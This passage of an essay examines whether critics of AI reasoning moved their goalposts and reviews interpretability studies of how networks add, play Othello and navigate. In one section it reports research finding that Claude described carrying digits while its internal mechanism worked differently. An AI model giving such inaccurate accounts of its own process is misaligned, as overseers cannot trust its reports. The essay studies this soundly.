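| Marcus, January 2020 | A network with no built-in grammar that converses and reasons | Models converse well; people still dispute whether they reason | Marcus credited later progress to added symbolic tools |
| Bender and Koller, July 2020 | A pure language model completing "Three plus five equals" | GPT-3 could already do such sums | Bender called the parrot phrase a description, not a hypothesis |
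| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | Trustworthy intelligence from more data alone | A later model passed most of their examples, but models still make errors | Marcus said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall |
| Pinker, June 2022 | Nothing outright; he doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders | Larger models avoid most of them | He had already said that this would not settle his question |
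| Kambhampati's group, 2022 to early 2024 | Language models that plan by themselves | Standard models failed on disguised problems; o1 solved about half | They called o1 a new kind of model and tested it |
| McCoy and colleagues, 2023 | Accuracy that doesn't depend on how probable the answer is | GPT-4's accuracy did depend on it, and so did o1's | They reported both the weakness and o1's improvement |
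| Chollet, mid-2024 | Success on new puzzles by simply enlarging language models | o3 succeeded after a different kind of training | He called o3 a breakthrough, but not general intelligence |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024 | Equal scores when only names and numbers change | GPT-4o's scores were almost equal | They said a true reasoner would show no variation |
| Marcus, November 2026 | Current AI proving the Riemann hypothesis without expert guidance | Still open | – |

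The second column moves from sums to puzzles to a famous theorem. That would be a retreat if one person had written it all, but Marcus is the only critic who appears more than once. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) shows how easily separate views can be mistaken for one. It moves from Apple's study of collapsing accuracy, to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to new doubts from the Santa Fe Institute. The Santa Fe researchers had not said they would accept whatever evidence would have satisfied Apple's researchers.

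### Marcus and the added tools

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as explicit rules, variables and ordinary computer code. In 2018 he compared deep learning to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. A month after his essay on GPT-2, he proposed a hybrid built around "cognitive models" in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020).

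This recommendation was risky because prominent researchers thought it was wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared it in 2018 to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as still saying that adding a symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Marcus therefore deserves credit for the success of models that can run code. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he points to Grok 4, whose scores on a very hard exam rose sharply when it had tools.

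But he has applied the word "neurosymbolic" more and more broadly. In the same essay, he uses it for a model's calls to Python, searches through several candidate solutions, and training data generated by rules. He suspects that even GPT-4 was not a pure language model, because it may have had symbolic filters in its safety guardrails. If a filter is enough to disqualify a model, hardly any product on the market is a pure language model, and a product's success could almost never refute a claim about pure language models.

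His account of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the problem. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written in April 2026, he describes a file from its leaked source code with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But almost all software has if-then branches, including the website of any chatbot. To find out how much the branches contribute, someone has to keep the surrounding code fixed and change the model. Public coding leaderboards do something like this by running many models in one small program, and the scores differ greatly. In Corrêa's planning tests, where the models had no tools, GPT-3.5 solved nothing and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two thirds of the problems. Tools can't explain that difference, though symbolic checks may have helped in training.

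Marcus had also named a result that would count against him. In his GPT-2 essay, he calls that model "treeless" because it has no built-in sentence structures that many linguists consider innate. If a treeless system "really could converse and reason", he wrote, it would vindicate Hinton. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is treeless in this sense. But in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, an essay of February 2025, Marcus counts R1 as evidence for his own view, because its training used a "rule-based reward system" to check some answers. A rule that marks answers right or wrong doesn't put sentence trees or variables into the network. He can still deny that R1 reasons because it isn't reliable. But current models at least come close to meeting his condition, so he would then need to say how reliable a model has to be.

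In that essay, he reviews *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his much-mocked 2022 article, and admits that it did not anticipate how well OpenAI's research tool Deep Research might work. He also notes one more huge advance since 2022. The article had not predicted exactly one, but he calls the outcome "broadly consistent" with its warnings. Those warnings might also have been consistent with a prediction of no further advances, or of two.

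His central claim is still that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he traces this claim to a 1998 paper. The trophies and the grape juice were examples of it, so he did not move the line by replacing them.

Marcus's comments on mathematics in 2026 are mostly about how far the ability extends. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he called the unit distance result "clearly impressive" and printed an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thought the real technical news was that a model reasoning in text had produced the result without the intricate software of earlier systems. That fits poorly with the view that progress comes from symbolic tools. Computational Complexity reports that Marcus considers the proof AI-assisted,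 whereas OpenAI and the mathematicians who checked it indicate that AI generated it. In October, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, he allowed that OpenAI's new system could be a real step toward general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean that works nowhere else. He wanted to know its failure rate and how it was trained, which are reasonable questions.

Marcus announced his remedy beforehand and has kept the same central claim, but he now defines the remedy more widely, which protects that claim from refutation. He also says, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, that a hybrid is only a starting point. This is consistent with the four steps he set out in 2020, but it lets him credit a hybrid's success to the first step and blame its failure on the lack of the other three.

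### Kambhampati and a new kind of model

Kambhampati's group made a narrower claim. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they argued that auto-regressive language models, which write one token at a time, cannot plan or check their own plans by themselves. They proposed that the model suggest plans and separate programs check them.

When o1 did far better on disguised problems, the group called it a "large reasoning model" because OpenAI said it had trained o1 differently. They introduced the name within about a week of o1's release, in the paper that reported its success on a test they had published two years earlier. They then tested the new kind of model on longer plans and impossible goals, where it could have succeeded but mostly failed. This makes the new name look less like an escape, though a critic can always say that whatever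 succeeds isn't a language model.

So the critics narrowed their claim honestly, but part of the original claim was wrong. DeepSeek has described R1's training in detail, and R1 is a single network that writes one token at a time. It solved 157 of Corrêa's planning problems without tools or an outside checker. "Auto-regressive models cannot plan by themselves" was therefore too broad, and the claim can now cover only models without this further training. Kambhampati's group has since described such training as a way of compiling a checker's verdicts into the model. That description suggests a new test, because a model trained this way should plan worse in areas where its developers had no checker to train it with.

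### Chollet on o3

When Chollet introduced his puzzles in 2019, he suggested that a system searching through small programs might solve them. When he helped launch the ARC Prize in June 2024, he argued that making language models larger would not be enough.

OpenAI announced o3's high score that December. The same day, Chollet wrote that it was a genuine breakthrough and that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. He speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning much as a program might search through other programs, which would fit his earlier views. But Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, soon described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and said that o3 had more of the same training. If McAleese was right, Chollet was wrong about the search but could still claim that scaling up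 text prediction was not enough.

He also said that o3 was not general intelligence. A critic could call this a retreat, especially as the organisers had put "AGI" into the name of the test that year. But in the same announcement he predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the second edition, and early systems scored under 20%. He also said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that rule, he should concede if ARC Prize builds its fourth edition from tasks that most people can't do because it can no longer find easy ones that AI fails.

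### From the base model to the whole system

Marcus, Kambhampati and Chollet all came to treat the newest systems as different from the ones they had criticised. Some defenders of AI accuse other critics of failing to make this distinction. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper objects to journalists who still describe ChatGPT and Claude as programs that guess the next word. She installed the base version of GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. She argues that almost all the intelligent behaviour of today's products comes from training done after the base model is built.

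GPT-2 is a base model, but it is also very small and old, so her demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of later training. GPT-3 was also a base model, and it could answer many questions when its prompt included a few examples. One reader objected in the comments that later training only shifts a model's predictions, and that most of its information comes from the base model. The objection is fair about where the information comes from, but we can't infer from it how well the finished system reasons.

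Critics can be accused of being out of date if they keep calling new systems text predictors, or of dodging if they change the label. They can avoid both charges by keeping the old claim and its result tied to the old system and making a separate claim about the new one. Kambhampati's group did this. Marcus did it less clearly, because "pure language model" came to mean something few people still use.

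Defenders can also change what is being judged. They do this when they credit language models alone with solving a problem that a model, a proof checker and an expert solved together.

### What "Line Goes Up?" rules out

Fodor extended the objection to reasoning models in February 2025, before they had been independently tested much. He described the models as producing many candidate chains of reasoning and using learned rules of thumb to choose among the chains. In his view, the models match and mimic reasoning steps from their training text, and combine the steps in ways that training has rewarded.

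The model is now supposed to copy steps instead of answers. This makes the claim harder to refute, because a new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps. Fodor adds that the rules for combining steps may be complex but "superficial". Unless he says what would make a rule deep, any success could come from a superficial rule that is complex enough.

His conclusion is more specific. He says models lack reasoning that stays the same under irrelevant changes to a problem's format, style, numbers or context. If he is right, no model should stay as accurate after such changes. When Corrêa's planning problems had random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 94% of its successes and GPT-5 about 74%, while the conventional planner kept all of them. Gemini came close to the consistency Fodor said models lack, at least for this kind of problem and change. Fodor set no threshold, so he could call 94%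 either a failure or a near miss.

He also objected that a model could reach the answers to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by clever guessing, because the problems require only final answers. Later work has answered this objection with proofs in Lean, which don't have this weakness. He wasn't moving the line when he asked for more than a number, but by that standard the proofs of 2026 should count for a lot.

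### Critics who changed their minds

After Deep Blue, Hofstadter decided that chess needed less thought than he had supposed. In 2022 he still found GPT-3 clueless. It had given him a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Aaronson counts him among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but notes that he was also terrified of how powerful its successors might become.

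In a 2023 interview with Game Thinking TV, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had long thought that a mind depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals run in only one direction, and that this showed he had been naive. He had responded to chess programs by lowering his opinion of chess, but this time he doubted his own theory. He remained critical of what the models wrote, and in The Atlantic that summer he criticized GPT-4's imitation of his prose in detail.

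The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a more limited concession in 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". Both men's changes of mind show that evidence can change a sceptic's view, though they don't prove that models reason.

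### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges took it for the human in 73% of games, more often than they picked the actual person. Without those instructions, they picked it in 36%. They chose ELIZA in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%.

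Anyone who accepted Turing's game as a sufficient test and later changed the criterion would have moved the line. Turing died in 1954, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended the test in 1985, died a year before this result. Dennett had insisted on an unrestricted test in which judges probe as hard as they like, so he could have consistently denied that five minutes of small talk was enough.

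Many of today's critics never accepted the Turing test, so they did not need a new objection in 2025. Searle's room and Block's table of stored conversations, both more than forty years old, are arguments that passing it would not be enough. In 2014 Marcus proposed replacing it with a test of whether a program could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. Pinker complained in 2022 that the test had produced "70 years of unhelpful reminders of how easy it is to fool an observer".

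The results also support the critics. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a persona, though its training was the same, so the test was sensitive to how the model presented itself. Judges picked GPT-4o, which could write programs, as the human about as often as ELIZA, which could do little more than match keywords. Someone who thinks models are excellent mimics should expect them to do well at a game of imitation, so a pass is poor evidence against the mimicry objection.

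A critic who cited failures on the test as evidence that machines don't think can't fairly call the test irrelevant now. But this charge applies only to particular critics, and supporting it requires evidence of what they said earlier.

### An experiment on the AI effect

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for the AI effect in the general public. They noticed that people often responded to AI's successes by talking about what it still couldn't do, or by calling it mere mimicry. They listed twenty human attributes, ten that they thought people shared with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division.

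They then had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rate how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In another experiment, just mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to rate shared attributes, such as logic and language, as less essential to being human, but found that they did not. This matters because someone who moved the line on reasoning would be more likely to say that reasoning had never been so important.

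The experiments compared groups, and nobody had to commit to a standard before reading the article, so they don't show that any one participant changed a criterion, let alone that expert critics behave this way. Participants were also asked what is essential to being human, and someone can value love more after reading about AI without misjudging what a machine can do. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin say they ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT became widely known.

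Researchers could test critics directly by asking them to write down what result would change their minds, waiting until a model achieved it, and then asking them again. A comparison group would answer the same questions about a result that had not yet happened. If critics whose standard had been met revised it more often than the comparison group did, that would be evidence of the pattern Alexander described.

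## Whether the way an answer is produced can settle the question

Some critics have always judged models by how they produce their answers, so they have no reason to change their standard when models improve. They accept that a model can answer new problems correctly, but say it is still imitating. Ned Block's hypothetical machine, which looks up every reply in a table, is the extreme case of a process that could give good answers without counting as reasoning. It is hard to say what process a real model uses, and which processes would count as reasoning.

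### A fixed rule from text to probabilities

Højer (2025) gives a formal version of this argument in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. He starts from common definitions of reasoning, which describe it as something like thinking about a matter logically and systematically to draw a conclusion. He then argues in two steps that language models don't do this.

The first step describes a trained model mathematically. The model takes in at most *L* tokens at once, from a fixed vocabulary *V*. Its parameters no longer change, so the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next token. The model is therefore a rule κ that assigns to each text *x* of up to *L* tokens the probabilities κ(· | *x*) for the next token. Mathematicians call such a rule a Markov kernel. In a process that follows one, the next state depends only on the current state, which here is the last *L* tokens.

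The second step is about where the rule comes from. Training adjusts κ to match the frequencies in a body of text, which does not require κ to respect logic. If the text is mostly logical, κ will pick up many of its patterns, but only as statistical regularities.

Højer concludes that any logical consistency in the output is approximate and not guaranteed. He defines two ways to measure it. If *t* changes a text without changing its logic, for example by replacing names, then κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) should differ by no more than some small ε. If *y* follows from *x* by a rule of logic, then κ(*y* | *x*) should be at least 1 − δ. For a perfect reasoner, ε and δ would be zero. Højer cites the Apple studies of altered school problems and of the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that language models fall short. He proposes that researchers speak of "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising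 from data, instead of reasoning.

The first step is true, but it rules out almost nothing. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states, and its program determines each state from the one before. This rule is also a Markov kernel, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. A laptop running Lean, which does little except apply logical rules, therefore fits the description. So fitting the description doesn't show that a system lacks a logical procedure, and neither does the fact that it "only predicts the next token".

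Describing a language model as a Markov model leaves open how its network calculates the probabilities. The model can't look them up in a table with a row for every context, as the old n-gram programs did, because that table, like the one in Block's machine, would be far too large to store. Højer acknowledges that the rule in a language model is only implicit and that simple Markov models are much less expressive, and he asks whether this extra complexity should change how we think of the computation. It has to if we are asking whether the model follows a general procedure.

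His second step is stronger, since training does not guarantee logical behaviour. But a model may still be able to behave logically without that guarantee. Similarly, a tired programmer may write a correct sorting program even though nobody can guarantee it, and we can find out whether it is correct by examining it.

The measures ε and δ could have made Højer's version testable, but he says that measuring them would "do no more than illustrate the stability" of κ. On his view, a model that scored zero on both would be a very stable kernel that still didn't reason. Højer can take this position, but he also cites failures of consistency as evidence for his view. Those failures can't do much to support it if consistent answers would not count against it.

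### Reasoning as behaviour

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, by Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie, takes the opposite view of much the same facts. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be "purely behavioral". They point out that children learn to reason partly by copying others, and that adults use shortcuts whose principles they have never understood. They accept that "stochastic parrot" suited the early models, that reasoning models lack common sense and any grounding in the world, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

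Højer could agree with nearly all of this and still refuse to call it reasoning. The two papers differ mainly over whether "reasoning" requires a logical process, which can't be settled by test scores.

Kempt and Lavie can't ignore the process, though. Someone who copies an answer from the back of the book produces a correct solution, but not through her own intellectual capacity. Applying their definition therefore requires knowing something about how a model got its answer. They rely mostly on the steps a reasoning model writes out, which look like a person thinking aloud. But they also cite research in which a model did just as well on a task when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written steps. Højer cites an experiment in which nonsensical steps still improved performance on some tasks. So a model's written steps may tell us little about how it reached the answer.

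### Opening the network

A network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers that recalculate it. Researchers who have the parameters can read all of these numbers, but working out what they represent is hard. One method is to train a small separate program, called a probe, to recover some fact from the numbers. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so researchers also switch off some components, or change the numbers, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

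The process version of the mimicry objection can be tested by examining how a model produces its answers. If the model only mimics, researchers should find that it relies on stored cases and surface cues. Finding a general procedure instead would count against the objection.

### Addition by rotation

The clearest example of a general procedure comes from a very small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) ordered pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all of those right and most of the others wrong, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

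Nanda and colleagues then worked out what it was calculating. The network represents each number *a* as an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It combines the angles of *a* and *b* with the school identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching one for the sine, so that adding two numbers becomes turning through one angle and then another. For every possible answer *c*, it then calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

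With only one value of *k*, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number just above it about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else instead, performance improved slightly.

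This network is a Markov kernel in Højer's sense, since it is a fixed rule from a short input to a set of probabilities. Its average penalty on the unseen pairs, −log *p*, was about 2.4 × 10^−7. There are roughly 8,900 such pairs, so their penalties total about 0.002, and no single penalty can exceed that total. The network therefore gave the right answer a probability of more than 99.7% for every unseen pair. If we treat this kind of addition as the rule of inference, Højer's δ is below 0.003 throughout, which anyone can check even though training did not guarantee it.

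The network switched from memorising to the general method only when training included some extra pressure, such as a penalty on large parameters, which supports Højer. Without such pressure, it memorised the examples and failed on new pairs.

The general method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400. At that point the network was still failing on unseen pairs because what it had memorised interfered, so anyone who judged it by its answers would have called it a pure memoriser.

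*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images, so the method is not specific to one design. But each network learned only a single task with a small, fixed set of numbers. These results refute the claim that a network trained on examples can't acquire a general procedure, but they don't show how often large language models do.

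### A board the network never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried something closer to language. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, which keep changing. Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without the board or the rules.

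The model's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after excluding every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

A probe could recover the state of each square from the network's internal numbers with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the numbers so that the probe read one square differently, and checked which moves the network now predicted as legal. If the network was using the board, its predictions should fit the altered position. They did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, against 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The result was just as good on positions that no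 legal game could reach, where the average was 0.06. A list of cues drawn from real games would not help with those positions, so this is strong evidence that the network works from something like a board.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe, which raised the suspicion that the probe was working out part of the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removes that suspicion. It shows that the network records squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, and that a much simpler probe can read the board in those terms. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board.

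None of this shows how the network works out the board from the list of moves. It might apply the rules of Othello or use many narrow rules that together give the same result.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found narrow rules of this kind in how language models do arithmetic. They gave short problems such as 226 − 68 to four openly available models, concentrating on Llama3-8B. They first identified the components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within these, about 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the answers right.

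Each unit responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more likely. Others respond when the first number is even or falls in a certain range. Many units together make 158 the most likely answer, and no single unit determines it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to patterns like these, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

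The researchers tested the explanation by switching units off. Disabling all the units for one pattern reduced accuracy more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others. When they disabled 25 units per layer chosen to match a particular problem, the model almost always got that problem wrong.

A defender of the mimicry objection can fairly claim this as support, because the model has no single method that covers all cases, and it makes mistakes that such a method would not. But the model doesn't store sums one by one either. About 3,200 units are important for addition, and most of them respond to broad patterns, while there are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers that total 1,000 or less. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation.

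They also traced the units through the training of one model, Pythia-6.9B. The rules appeared early and built up gradually, and unlike in Nanda's network, no general method replaced them. They note that their models read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes the school method hard to learn. They add that a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

### What Claude does and what it says it does

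In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study in the Transformer Circuits Thread of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer as near 92, while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

This method gives the exact answer if the rough path narrows it down to ten consecutive numbers, because only one of them ends in 5. If the estimate came out ten too low, Claude would answer 85, the same mistake a person makes by forgetting to carry the one. GPT-3's developers had taken its missing carries as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. They may have been right, but we can't tell from a wrong digit which method produced the answer.

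The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The mechanism was the same as before, and they found no sign of these steps in it. In their view, Claude learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition in a different way. Claude's account of its method was therefore mimicry in a fairly plain sense, even though the sum was not. Critics and defenders should both be careful about citing a model's account of its own reasoning.

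The component that handles "6 plus 9" was also active well beyond arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year, 1995, apparently because the volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. So Claude has memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, as schoolchildren do, but it also applies the fact where no sum is written out. This is hard to describe as matching surface patterns, because a bibliography and an addition problem look very different.

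Claude 3.5 Haiku gave these answers without writing out any steps. The researchers warn that their diagrams are simplified and capture only part of what happens in the model.

### Whether the rules fit together

A collection of narrow rules can behave like a general procedure until the task changes slightly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed tests to detect this. They first warn that a high rate of legal next moves can be misleading. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, even without any information about the board.

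They propose two stricter tests. The first, compression, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. When the sequences lead to different situations, the second test, distinction, checks whether the model can tell them apart by what can follow.

They tried these tests on networks trained to give directions between points in Manhattan. Some were trained on the shortest routes for real taxi journeys, some on shortest routes with random variations in street length, and some on random walks. All nearly always produced valid routes between new pairs of points, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But their compression scores, out of 1, were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 respectively. When two routes led to the same corner, the first two kinds of network usually allowed different onward directions after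 each.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the directions from the network trained on random routes. This map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips can't explain this, because adding errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

The practical test was a detour. At each turn, with some probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one. These are the percentages of routes that were still valid:

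| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied shortest routes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wanderings | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The first two rows are what the mimicry objection predicts. The networks had learned what good routes look like and failed once they left one. The third row fits the objection less well, because a network of the same basic design, also trained only to predict the next direction, coped with a random turn half the time. It had many more examples, but probably also better ones, since random routes include the wrong turns that sensible routes avoid. Similarly, Li's Othello network trained on random games did well on both of Vafa's tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. So how a network was trained to predict is a poor guide to what it has learned,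 unless we also know what was in the data.

Researchers gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, the same model often gave different answers about what could come next. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

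### Kepler's orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later asked, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), what a network relies on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. They trained one on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. Kepler could also predict orbits, from geometric patterns, but Newton found the law behind them and could apply it to other problems. To see whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions.

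Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The network's formulas were nonsense, such as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. When the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

One could object that the test was unfair because a network that sees only orbits can't learn a planet's mass, which is so much smaller than its sun's that it hardly affects the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection by including a couple of known forces from each test system in the further training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. The result is convincing for this network, but it doesn't show that the network predicted orbits by mimicry, because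 Kepler's laws are general too, and a system that had found them would also fail a test on forces.

They reached a similar conclusion about Othello. Networks that almost always made legal moves did not rely fully on the board when they learned a new task, and tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. But what the networks had learned was still useful, so having a model of the board is evidently a matter of degree. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, a transformer that had trained on Othello got 96% right, against 75% for one that started from scratch.

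The study also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models got 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, and the formulas that described them were not Newton's. These models can state Newton's law, so the failure suggests that they did not recognise it in unlabelled numbers. It is weaker evidence about whether they could apply the law if it were named, and five solar systems are too few for a general conclusion.

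Reasoning models also make the process harder to locate. A model that works through a problem in writing uses its earlier steps as input, so the procedure may lie partly in the text and partly in the network. For example, a network that adds by overlapping rules can still do long addition by writing out each column, so that it needs the rules only for single digits. Researchers who studied one token at a time would find those rules but miss the column-by-column method. They can test whether the written steps matter by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If an essential step is made wrong and the answer stays the same, the model probably got the answer some other way.

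### How general is general enough

The test was supposed to reveal either a store of memorised cases or a general procedure. Only Nanda's network clearly showed either, and it showed both, one after the other. The language models fell in between, using rules that each cover many cases but no rule that covers all of them. Højer can call these rules statistical regularities, while Kempt and Lavie can describe the same rules as reasoning by shortcuts.

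To choose between these descriptions, we have to decide how many cases a rule must cover before it stops being a surface cue. Nikankin and colleagues sorted their units by patterns that people can recognise, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Requiring a procedure with nothing memorised would not help, because long addition also depends on memorised single-digit sums.

Vafa's group came closest to fixing a standard beforehand. In their 2024 paper, they define a model as having recovered the rules behind its data if it allows every valid sequence and no others. But this requires perfection, and they set no lower score at which a model would count as having understood the rules. The network trained on random wanderings failed the compression test half the time but still found its way after most detours. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa says there is "definitely no consensus" on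 what it would mean for a model to understand something. His own criterion is a coherent model of the world that holds up in unfamiliar conditions.

The experiments suggest a more usable standard. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off one group of units, accuracy fell much more on some sums than on others, as one would expect if different units handled different sums. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance on the whole task fell to chance. A critic could therefore name a range of problems in advance and predict that, in any model, different components will be responsible for different problems. If the same few components turned out to handle the whole range, including problems unlike those in training, the critic would have been wrong about that model.

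Højer is well placed to make this kind of prediction because he plans to train small networks on artificial data whose logical structure he controls. He could choose values of ε and δ before he starts and say what he will conclude if a network meets them.

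## Whether people would pass the same tests, and what a fair test needs

Højer's perfect reasoner always gives the same answer when only the names in a problem change, and the Apple researchers expected the same of a true reasoner. People don't meet that standard, so if failing it shows that language models don't reason, it shows that people don't either. That is why Gilestro's concession test gives a person and a machine the same credit for the same answers. To apply that rule, researchers have to give people the problems too, and most of the studies of altered problems described so far did not.

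Without human results, a critic may call a model a mimic for a weakness that people share. The philosopher Cameron Buckner called this judging of other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation", and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to language models. Defenders can make the opposite mistake and excuse a model's failure by wrongly saying that people do the same thing.

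### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. Someone who relies on the question's resemblance to the original will still mention the horse.

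The researchers put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University, who each answered six questions on paper with no time limit. They had planned to accept only one answer per question, but some questions turned out to have other good answers. The scores below, in percent, count those as correct. The overall pattern was the same when only the planned answers counted.

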